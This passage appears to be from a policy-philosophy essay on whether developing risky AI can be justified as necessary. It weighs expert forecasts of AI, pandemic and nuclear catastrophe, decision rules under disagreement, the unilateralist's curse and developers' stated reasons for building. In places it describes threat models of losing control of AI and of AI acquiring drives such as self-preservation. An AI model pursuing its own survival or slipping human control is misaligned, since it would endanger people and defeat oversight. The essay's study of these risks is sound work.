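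| Who gave the estimate | What counts as a catastrophe | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts, 2026** | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| **AI risk specialists, 2025** | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| **AI experts, 2026** | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 5% if progress is rapid, 1% if it is slow |
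| **AI experts, 2022** | The same | 2030 | 0.35% |
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | The same | 2030 | 0.01% |

Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap. The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people have since changed their minds about AI. The 2022 experts also gave a figure 35 times higher than the superforecasters did, although both groups answered the same question.

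The Delphi definition's thresholds also differ in seriousness. Single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion, and few people would consider such a hurricane as bad as a million deaths. So the 21.5 percent figure doesn't show how likely the specialists thought a million deaths were, and a judge can't use it to decide whether AI is more likely than a pandemic to kill a million people.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the debate over AI risk use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping "existential risk" for human extinction, though many philosophers also apply the term to a permanent collapse of civilization.

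Anyone who claims that risky AI development is necessary has to apply the same threshold for catastrophe to AI and to the dangers it might reduce. Covid-19 killed about seven million people by official counts, which easily passes a threshold of one million deaths. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, but that was less than 3 percent of the world's population, far short of a threshold of 10 percent. A developer who counted every pandemic like Covid-19 as a catastrophe, but counted AI disasters only if they caused extinction, could make almost any system look worth building.

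Estimates of AI risk also depend on the period they cover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters saw an 80 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, this century. Their median date was 2047. If they are right, an estimate that stops at 2030 leaves out most of the years in which the most capable systems would exist.

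### Why experts disagree

Even with a shared definition and deadline, experts give very different answers. To find out why, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic machine learning researchers, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the risks were exaggerated. The other group saw future AI as an agent that might develop its own drives, such as self-preservation.

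Respondents who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

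That explanation goes further than the results support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could argue that they are the ones who lack knowledge.

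The sample was also small and perhaps unusual. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents worked in AI safety, most of them from the fellowship program that supported the survey. Field measured whether respondents agreed with statements, not what probabilities they assigned. Even so, 77 percent of respondents, including most of those outside AI safety, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

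In two studies, disagreement about AI risk persisted after reading or discussion, which suggests that ignorance is not its main cause. Field gave respondents short passages about AI, some with strong warnings, and found little change in their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier, much more thorough attempt in 2023, in which 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for two months. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

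The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The skeptics gave about a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group about 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous and how well society would respond before then.

Disagreement about several steps in an argument can compound. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

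1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy us.
4. People detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is about 66 percent. The chance of failure differs by a factor of nine at each step, so the overall risk differs by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues reject the optimistic figures and argue for a risk of at least 5 percent, although they also count a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction.

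The differences grow this large only if one person is more hopeful than the other at every step. Someone who was hopeful about the first and third steps and gloomy about the others would get 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.8 percent. But Field's two clusters suggest that people are often consistently hopeful or gloomy. A person who thinks of AI as a tool is likely to expect both that it won't have dangerous goals and that we could switch it off if it did.

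Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the experts all agreed.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

A developer who cites other dangers as a reason to build risky AI needs estimates of those dangers too. The best-known estimates date from 2020, when the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from AI that does not share human values, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. These were his own judgments, not survey results.

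The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament ranked the dangers differently. They estimated a 4 percent chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 1 percent for natural pathogens and 0.8 percent for engineered ones. The rankings can differ because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. Whether AI should be used mainly to reduce the risk of pandemics or of war may therefore depend on whether the priority is preventing deaths or preventing extinction.

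Newer studies use lower thresholds. In a 2024 study of nuclear risk by the same institute, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear disaster killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The experts thought a package of six policies, including better crisis communications between governments, could cut the risk by about half. None of those policies requires advanced AI, so a developer that promises to reduce nuclear risk has to compare its system with them.

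The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity and biology experts and superforecasters for *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published in July 2025. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year, which implies about 3 percent over ten years.

### Whether AI lowers or raises these dangers

AI could plausibly lower both risks. It might help scientists spot outbreaks sooner or design vaccines faster, and help inspectors check that countries are keeping to arms treaties. Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote that sophisticated AI may make humanity less likely to die by other means, but they do not say by how much.

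Researchers have produced more numerical estimates of how AI could increase risks. In the 2025 biosecurity survey, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year, or about 14 percent over ten years, if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to take years to reach this level, but tests showed that an OpenAI model released in April 2025 had already reached it. The experts thought safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent a year.

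These are still forecasts, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which an AI system meant for designing medicines generated thousands of possible chemical weapons, but designing a molecule is only one step towards making a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those using only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial suggests that a passing score on a written test overstates what a novice can do in a laboratory. But it is weak evidence about newer models, or about people who already have some training.

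There is less evidence about nuclear war. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could undermine deterrence and so tempt governments to attack, for instance if it let one country destroy another's weapons in a first strike. They do not estimate how likely this is.

The median expert on the 2026 panel also predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, compared with $46 billion if it is slow. This part of the survey asked mainly about harms, though, and the institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in the next one. The shortage of estimates of benefits is not evidence that the benefits are small.

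### Total risks and the difference an alternative would make

Most of these figures are total probabilities, but a claim that developing risky AI is necessary depends on how much the development changes the risk. If the AI risk is 10 percent, a developer could have added all ten points, added none, or lowered the risk from 12 percent. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point in another footnote, that someone choosing a safety strategy needs to know the probability of doom given that strategy, not the overall probability.

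The 2026 panel's two scenarios come closest to such a comparison. The median expert put AI risk by 2100 at 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress, a difference of 8 percentage points. The panel put the risk from all causes at 15 percent with rapid progress, which leaves roughly 5 points for everything except AI. The institute does not give a total for slow progress, but it reports that the median expert attributed about 30 percent of that total to AI. If AI's 2 points are 30 percent of the total, the total is about 6.7 percent, and the other dangers again account for roughly 5 points.

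On this rough estimate, the experts did not expect rapid AI progress to reduce other catastrophic risks noticeably. Even if it removed them all, it would avert only about 5 points of risk while adding 8, so it would fail the comparison even if a judge gave no extra weight to harming people who are not liable.

This calculation can mislead because it subtracts and divides medians, and the median answers to different questions may come from different experts. One expert might count a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help as an AI catastrophe, while another might count it as something else. The calculation also leaves out smaller disasters and the everyday deaths that Bostrom counts.

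The scenarios also don't describe choices. Progress might be slow because governments restrict AI, because a war disrupts the supply of computer chips, or because the science proves difficult, and these would not all carry the same risk. The forecasters did give one reason to think speed itself is dangerous: it leaves society less time to adapt.

Saeri and colleagues also asked their specialists to estimate each risk if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to about 12 percent, and the chance of one from competition between developers fell from about 17 to 7 percent. If those estimates are even roughly right, building without such precautions is hard to call necessary, because a less dangerous way of building is available. However, Saeri and colleagues did not ask which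 precautions would work or what they would cost, and they left the precautions undefined, so each specialist may have imagined different ones.

None of these researchers asked how much AI risk would change if one company held back while its rivals continued, or how much that company's system would reduce the risk of a pandemic compared with a vaccine program of the same cost. A survey could include both questions, and a developer could put them to outside forecasters before building the system.

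## Deciding when reasonable estimates conflict

Suppose a developer puts both questions to outside forecasters, and their answers differ by a factor of fifty. The developer still has to decide whether to build. Anyone judging its claim that building is necessary needs to know which disagreements affect that decision and how to handle them.

### A test for building now or waiting

A developer can build a system now, or wait t years and build it then. Comparing the two takes five more figures:

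- a, the AI risk if it builds now;
- b, the AI risk if it builds after the wait, including any danger from existing AI systems in the meantime;
- h, the risk each year of a catastrophe from other causes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war;
- s, the share of that yearly risk that the new system would remove;
- w, the extra weight on risk that the developer imposes on people who are not liable, which is at least 1.

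The test then takes four steps:

1. Building now instead of later raises AI risk by a − b. With the extra weight, this counts as w(a − b).
2. Over t years, the other dangers add up to a risk of about h × t. The system would remove a share s of this, so building now averts s × h × t.
3. Once the wait is over, the system exists either way, and its later benefits cancel out.
4. Building now therefore passes only if w(a − b) ≤ s × h × t.

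This is the earlier inequality applied to a delay, except that *a* now stands for AI risk and the averted risk is *s* × *h* × *t*. Even if the inequality holds, the developer does not have to build. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar allows that several options can satisfy the necessity condition at once, and that a defender may choose a gentler one and accept more danger.

For illustration, let h be 0.1 percent a year, s be 0.5 and t be 5. The limit is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.25 percentage points. Three people estimate the AI risk differently:

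| | a | b | a − b | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Pessimist** | 20% | 15% | 5 points | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Fatalist** | 20% | 19.9% | 0.1 points | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The pessimist's extra risk is 20 times the limit even at a weight of 1. The fatalist agrees with the pessimist about how dangerous AI is, but expects five years of safety work to achieve almost nothing, so she gets the optimist's result at every weight. The choice between building now and building later therefore depends on how much safer the wait would make the system, rather than on the headline probability that surveys and executives usually give.

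The headline probability does matter if the alternative is never to build. With the same h and s, going without the system gives up 0.05 percentage points of protection a year. At a weight of 1, that loss would take about 20 years to match the optimist's 1 percent and about 400 years to match the fatalist's 20 percent. The fatalist should therefore rank never building first, building now second and building in five years last.

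Nobody has measured how much waiting would help. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its growing computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of irreversibly losing control of AI. If the company starts with a period of pure safety research and finishes no more than a year late, the risk can fall to 8 percent. This gain of 67 points is far above the limit for a one-year wait, which is only 0.05.

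But the gain depends on how productive safety research is. Gan calculates that if it were less than about 57 percent as productive as it is in the scenario, no policy could keep both the monthly risk and the delay within the limits he considers. He also points out that a pause removes the danger of training stronger models but not the danger from models already in use.

In Bostrom's model, an early launch makes sense if safety progress is too slow to be worth waiting for. It also makes sense if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a simpler version of the same trade-off. In Bostrom's summary of it, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve the chance of a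 safe launch by no more than that year's background risk.

### What the test leaves out

The test treats all catastrophes as equally bad and adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. It also assumes that h stays constant and that the system starts protecting people on the day the developer finishes it. A system that needed three years to produce its first vaccine would reduce the risk by much less than 0.25 points over five years.

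Rivals affect both sides of this inequality, as they did in the earlier one. b must include the danger from any system that a rival would build during the wait, and the developer cannot count protection that the rival's system would provide anyway.

The limit of 0.25 points also leaves out ordinary deaths. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day, about 310 million people would die during a five-year wait, or 3.9 percent of eight billion. If the system would have prevented all those deaths from the first day, the limit would rise to about 4.1 points. The optimist and the fatalist would then pass even at very high weights, but the pessimist would still fail. That assumption is extremely generous, and the calculation counts only people now alive. In a comment on his paper, Bostrom says he would not endorse this moral standpoint all things considered. Anyone who also counts future generations will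 treat extinction as far worse than 310 million deaths.

Finally, building now has to pass the test against every possible length of wait. Suppose the optimist thinks most of the improvement would come early, with the risk falling from 1 to 0.92 percent in the first year. A one-year wait would then remove 0.08 percentage points of AI risk, while building now would avert only 0.05 points of other risks. Building now fails against a one-year wait, so it is unnecessary even though it passes against a five-year wait.

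### Five rules for two estimates

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether to build. If both estimates are reasonable and w is 1, the answer depends on which rule a judge uses to deal with them:

| Rule | Extra AI risk to compare with 0.25 points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Act on one's own estimate** | 0.1 for the optimist, 5 for the pessimist | The optimist builds and the pessimist waits |
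| **Take the arithmetic mean** | 2.55 | Wait |
| **Take the geometric mean** | About 0.71 | Wait |
| **Require a pass on every reasonable estimate** | 0.1 and 5 | Wait |
| **Accept a pass on any reasonable estimate** | 0.1 or 5 | Build |

Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask what people should believe when someone equally well informed and equally good at judging reaches a different conclusion. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who have been right equally often in the past divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, since neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake. That counts against an optimist who builds risky AI on the strength of his own estimate alone. But if one friend had got $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other could safely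 ignore that answer.

Thomas Kelly has defended people who keep their view when others disagree. He argues that if one person has weighed the evidence correctly and the other has not, the evidence still favors the first person's conclusion, and splitting the difference would ignore that. This may be right about belief, but it is little help to a developer, because the pessimist can make the same argument. An outsider can't tell which of them has weighed the evidence correctly from how sure they are.

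It is also hard to say who counts as a peer. Adam Elga, who thinks peers' views deserve equal weight, notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, and so may not regard each other as peers. Field's two clusters of AI researchers also disagree about AI's likely goals and whether people could switch it off, so they may not regard each other as peers either. But if those disagreements were a good reason for each group to ignore the other, people could dismiss almost any opponent by pointing out how often they disagree.

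Discussion does not always resolve conflicting estimates. The skeptics and worried forecasters who spent two months on AI risk together in 2023 still disagreed at the end by a factor of more than 100. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideally rational people who start with the same prior probabilities cannot knowingly disagree about what the probability is now. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, observe that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

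If discussion fails, a judge might take the arithmetic mean of the estimates. If the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, the mean is the expected extra risk, which here is half of 0.1 plus half of 5, or 2.55 points. But the highest estimates dominate the mean. With these figures, the case for building fails once about 3 percent of a panel agrees with the pessimist, so a few people who exaggerate could decide the outcome.

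The geometric mean is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. It suits estimates that differ by large factors because it treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equal errors. Building would fail on this mean only if at least about 23 percent of the panel agreed with the pessimist. The choice of mean can reverse the result. If nine forecasters agree with the optimist and one with the pessimist, building fails on the arithmetic mean, which is 0.59 points, but passes on the geometric mean, which is 0.15.

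But very low estimates can dominate the geometric mean. If a third forecaster thinks that waiting would lower the risk by only 0.0001 points, the geometric mean falls from 0.71 to 0.04. The method also fails if a forecaster thinks that waiting would make AI more dangerous, because that estimate is negative, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The arithmetic mean is more defensible for a decision about imposing risk. If there really is a 10 percent chance that the pessimist is right, people face an expected extra risk of 0.59 points, and the geometric mean leaves out most of it. But this is a reason to weight each estimate by how much trust it deserves, rather than to give each person's estimate equal weight.

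Averaging also assumes that the evidence supports a single number. Some economists and philosophers think it often supports only a range, called an imprecise probability. Truman Bewley proposed that people should leave the status quo only for an option that is better on every probability in the range. If waiting is the status quo, this means risky development must pass on every reasonable estimate. Isaac Levi held that an option is permissible if it is best on at least one probability in the range, which means risky development needs to pass on only one reasonable estimate.

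Requiring a project to pass under every estimate gives the people at risk strong protection, because the developer has to answer each reasonable objection. But one extreme estimate is enough to stop a project. The rule therefore needs a way to exclude estimates like the $450 restaurant bill, and whoever decides which estimates are reasonable will often decide the outcome. The rule can also favor building. If building were the status quo, a critic would have to show that waiting was better under every estimate, and she would fail under the optimist's.

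Allowing a plan that passes on any one estimate respects disagreement among informed people, and no developer has to act on a view it thinks is false. But a company can nearly always find a qualified person who thinks its plan is safe. In this example, Levi's rule permits waiting as well as building, because waiting is best on the pessimist's estimate. A developer relying on the rule could therefore say that it was allowed to build, but not that it had to.

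### Precaution when nobody trusts the numbers

*Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, records the argument that it is invalid to assign any probability to AI doom because the scenarios depend on unknown mechanisms. Speakers who say this are usually dismissing the risk. But a developer who agreed with them could not also claim that building now adds only 0.1 points of risk, and would therefore have no support for its claim that building now is necessary.

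The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should identify each policy's worst possible outcome and choose the policy that rules out the worst of these outcomes. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein returns to the maximin rule and applies it to AI. He uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A will bring either $100 or a bullet, option B will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the probabilities. Choosing B seems sensible. Gardiner, following John Rawls, thinks maximin is a good rule if three conditions hold: reliable probabilities are missing, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they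 give up by avoiding it. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

AI development clearly meets the second condition, and perhaps the first. It is much less clear that people would care little about what they gave up. Sunstein himself says that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety. He also imagines a society that faces many catastrophes of unknown probability and many serious dangers that are, say, 90 percent likely. If it spent all it had on preventing the catastrophes, it would have nothing left for the likely dangers.

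Sunstein's later view is therefore more qualified. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case does not require giving up too much. A short delay meets these conditions better than a permanent ban, because the developer still gets most of the benefits.

Another difficulty with maximin is that it compares options only by their worst outcomes, which are the same here, so it gives no reason to prefer either option. AI might kill everyone if the developer builds it now, but if the developer waits five years, an engineered pandemic might kill everyone first, or the AI system built later might.

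The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a version that avoids this tie by comparing the worst reasonable estimate for each option. The pessimist estimates a total risk of 20.25 percent for building now, including the 0.25 percentage points that the system would not remove, and 15.5 percent for waiting. Both figures are higher than any of the optimist's, so they are the ones to compare. The figure for waiting is lower, so the developer should wait. If the fatalist replaced the pessimist, the worst estimates would be 20.25 percent for building now and 20.4 percent for waiting, and the developer should build.

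Total ignorance about probabilities is rare. Sunstein thinks regulators more often face "bounded uncertainty", in which they can put a probability within a range but cannot say more. A range can be enough for a decision. If every reasonable estimate put the extra risk of building now between 0.5 and 5 points, they would all exceed the 0.25-point limit, so nobody would need to agree on a number. The disagreement between the optimist and the pessimist is harder because their estimates fall on either side of the limit.

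People who want a halt often argue more directly from what we don't know. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, so governments should set conservative limits and stop well before that point. This is a good reason to leave a margin for error, but how large it should be again depends on what people lose by waiting.

### The unilateralist's curse

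Acting on one's own estimate carries an additional risk when several developers are able to build. Suppose five developers are considering a system that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one builds it. With 20 developers, that chance rises to 88 percent. In general, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each developer's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of developers.

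Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone in the example is careful and public-spirited, the person with the most favorable estimate decides for everybody, and the most favorable of several estimates is usually too high. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the one who most overestimated what the prize is worth.

Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported about two dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, and Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Another example is Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and decided to tell colleagues. Bostrom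 and his co-authors credit that decision with starting the British bomb project.

Developers could reduce the danger by sharing their evidence before anyone acts. If they cannot, each can require a higher estimate of the project's value before building. A developer that is the only one willing to build should ask what the others may have noticed. In one version of the model, the value of a project and the errors in judging it vary by the same typical amount. An agent acting alone should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate of about half that amount, and with four, the full amount. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent, because agents who allow for the curse can avoid much of it.

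The third remedy is to let the group decide. A developer could keep its own opinion and still accept a majority vote, so nobody has to settle the philosophical dispute over what peers should believe. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines.

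It matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they judged it a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among AI companies would leave out everyone who thought the technology too dangerous to build, as well as the billions of people who would bear the risk. So if the leading companies agree that building is worthwhile, their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

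One objection is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been too timid for other reasons. Nobody could look back on a failure that killed everybody, so a good record for past dissenters is weak evidence about acts that might.

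The curse can also prevent restraint. If a beneficial pause works only when all five developers join, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will refuse and the pause will fail.

### Correlated errors and financial interest

The 41 percent figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. Real AI companies read the same research, use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to share some errors. In the extreme case, they would all be right or all be wrong. The next table compares that case with independent errors and shows what happens if each developer's chance of error doubles.

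| | At least one of the five builds | A majority would vote to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors, 10% each** | 41% | 0.9% |
| **One shared error, 10%** | 10% | 10% |
| **Independent errors, 20% each** | 67% | 5.8% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because extra developers no longer add chances to go wrong. But shared errors also make voting useless as a safeguard, since five votes based on the same mistake provide no more evidence than one. The developers would do better to ask people who use different methods and evidence.

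Financial interest might make errors both more common and more alike, even among people who are trying to be honest. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of students read the same file on a motorcycle accident and predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When the students knew beforehand which side they would represent, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,500 more than the defendants'. When they learned this only after reading the file, the gap was about $7,000. An interest can therefore change how people read the evidence, not only what they say about it.

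An AI company has an interest in thinking that AI risk is low, that a delay would achieve little, and that its rivals are close behind. The resulting errors lean in the same direction at every company, so averaging the companies' estimates does not cancel them out. Skeptics can fairly say that people who warn about AI for a living have interests too. Both are reasons to prefer estimates from people with nothing to gain either way, although few experts are in that position.

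A developer's interests affect its values as well as its estimates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to build AI as a case in which private actors impose harms on others that they do not bear themselves, and argues that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race. A company's owners would die in an extinction like everyone else, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk and could receive an enormous share of the profits. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related conclusion that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. So a developer might accept every figure in the pessimist's estimate and still want to build. It would then fail the test because it gave other people's lives too little weight, which better forecasts would not correct.

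### Who has to prove what

When the evidence leaves the question open, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, and versions of the precautionary principle differ on this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known statements of the principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 makes the weaker claim, that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 says that people should take precautions and that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

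Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the principle to human extinction by AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about the probability of catastrophe. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Such an obligation on governments would not determine what a company has to prove, though a government could meet it by placing a burden of proof on companies.

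There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It holds most of the evidence, and it is imposing a risk on people who have not waived their right against it. A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a catastrophe. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) compares precaution against irreversible harm to buying an option, since regulators accept a loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The developer could answer that delay also does irreversible harm, because people will die while it waits. That is a fair point, but it justifies limiting how much the developer must prove, not shifting the burden to the people at risk.

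The developer should have to show that the extra risk of building now is within the limit, but not that its system is safe, which may be impossible to prove. How sure it must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that either the optimist or the pessimist is right. With the figures used here and a weight of 1, building now passes only if the developer is at least about 97 percent sure that the pessimist is wrong. At a weight of 2, it must be about 99.5 percent sure.

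If other dangers were ten times as great, the limit would be 2.5 points, and at a weight of 1 the developer would need to be only about 51 percent sure. A developer with strong evidence of a coming pandemic may therefore act on a disputed estimate that would not justify building in ordinary times, but it would have to show that evidence too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes duties for researchers who make claims about safety, including openness about their work, adversarial testing of their systems, and regular audits of their own uncertainty. A developer that had done all this could at least point to more than its own estimate when the pessimist objected.

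## Testing the claims AI developers have made

Developers and their supporters give three main reasons for building advanced AI despite its dangers: it will reduce other serious dangers, less careful developers would build it anyway, and delay causes deaths. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended its strategy in long public essays, and the company has written down when it would pause.

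The table shows how each reason is judged by four standards: the speaker's sincere belief, what the speaker could reasonably believe after proper inquiry, pooled evidence, and the facts.

| | Sincere belief | Reasonable belief | Pooled evidence | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI will reduce other grave dangers** | Probably passes | Not shown, because nobody making the claim has estimated the net reduction | Not shown, and expert forecasts suggest little net reduction | Cannot be determined |
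| **Less careful developers would build it anyway** | Probably passes | Passes as a prediction about rivals, but does not show that joining them lowers the risk | The same | Rivals are building, but what they would have done without this developer cannot be determined |
| **Delay costs lives** | Probably passes | Passes as a reason to keep delays short, but not to avoid them | Cannot be determined, because nobody knows how fast waiting lowers the risk | Cannot be determined beforehand |

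### Protection against other dangers

Bostrom writes that superintelligence "offers a chance to eliminate or greatly mitigate the baseline threats", among which he counts war and new biological weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, forecasts more specifically that "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years." He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This story is good evidence that he is sincere, but not evidence about when AI could deliver such cures.

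Neither of them says how far AI would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. A cure for cancer would not prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so the forecast about disease supports the claim about delay but gives little support to this one. AI may also make pandemics more likely. In the same essay, Amodei lists bioterrorism among AI's serious risks. The biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected highly capable AI to multiply the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic by five unless governments and companies added safeguards. A developer who claims that AI would make catastrophe less likely therefore needs to estimate its net effect, counting the risks it adds as well as those it reduces.

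Developers can also easily count a benefit twice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that AI systems are "likely to be among our best tools for defending against AI" that someone builds carelessly or uses maliciously. If so, careful development lowers AI risk. But a developer that has already lowered its estimate of AI risk to account for this protection cannot count it again among the dangers averted.

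In the developer's defense, nobody could have reliably estimated what antibiotics or computers would do before they existed. That is a good reason to fund research with uncertain results, but a weaker reason to endanger people who have not agreed to the risk, especially if existing models could do much of the same medical research. The developer would have to show what its next, more dangerous model would add.

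### Less careful rivals

Amodei says that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its promise to pause. In the original version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, the company promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

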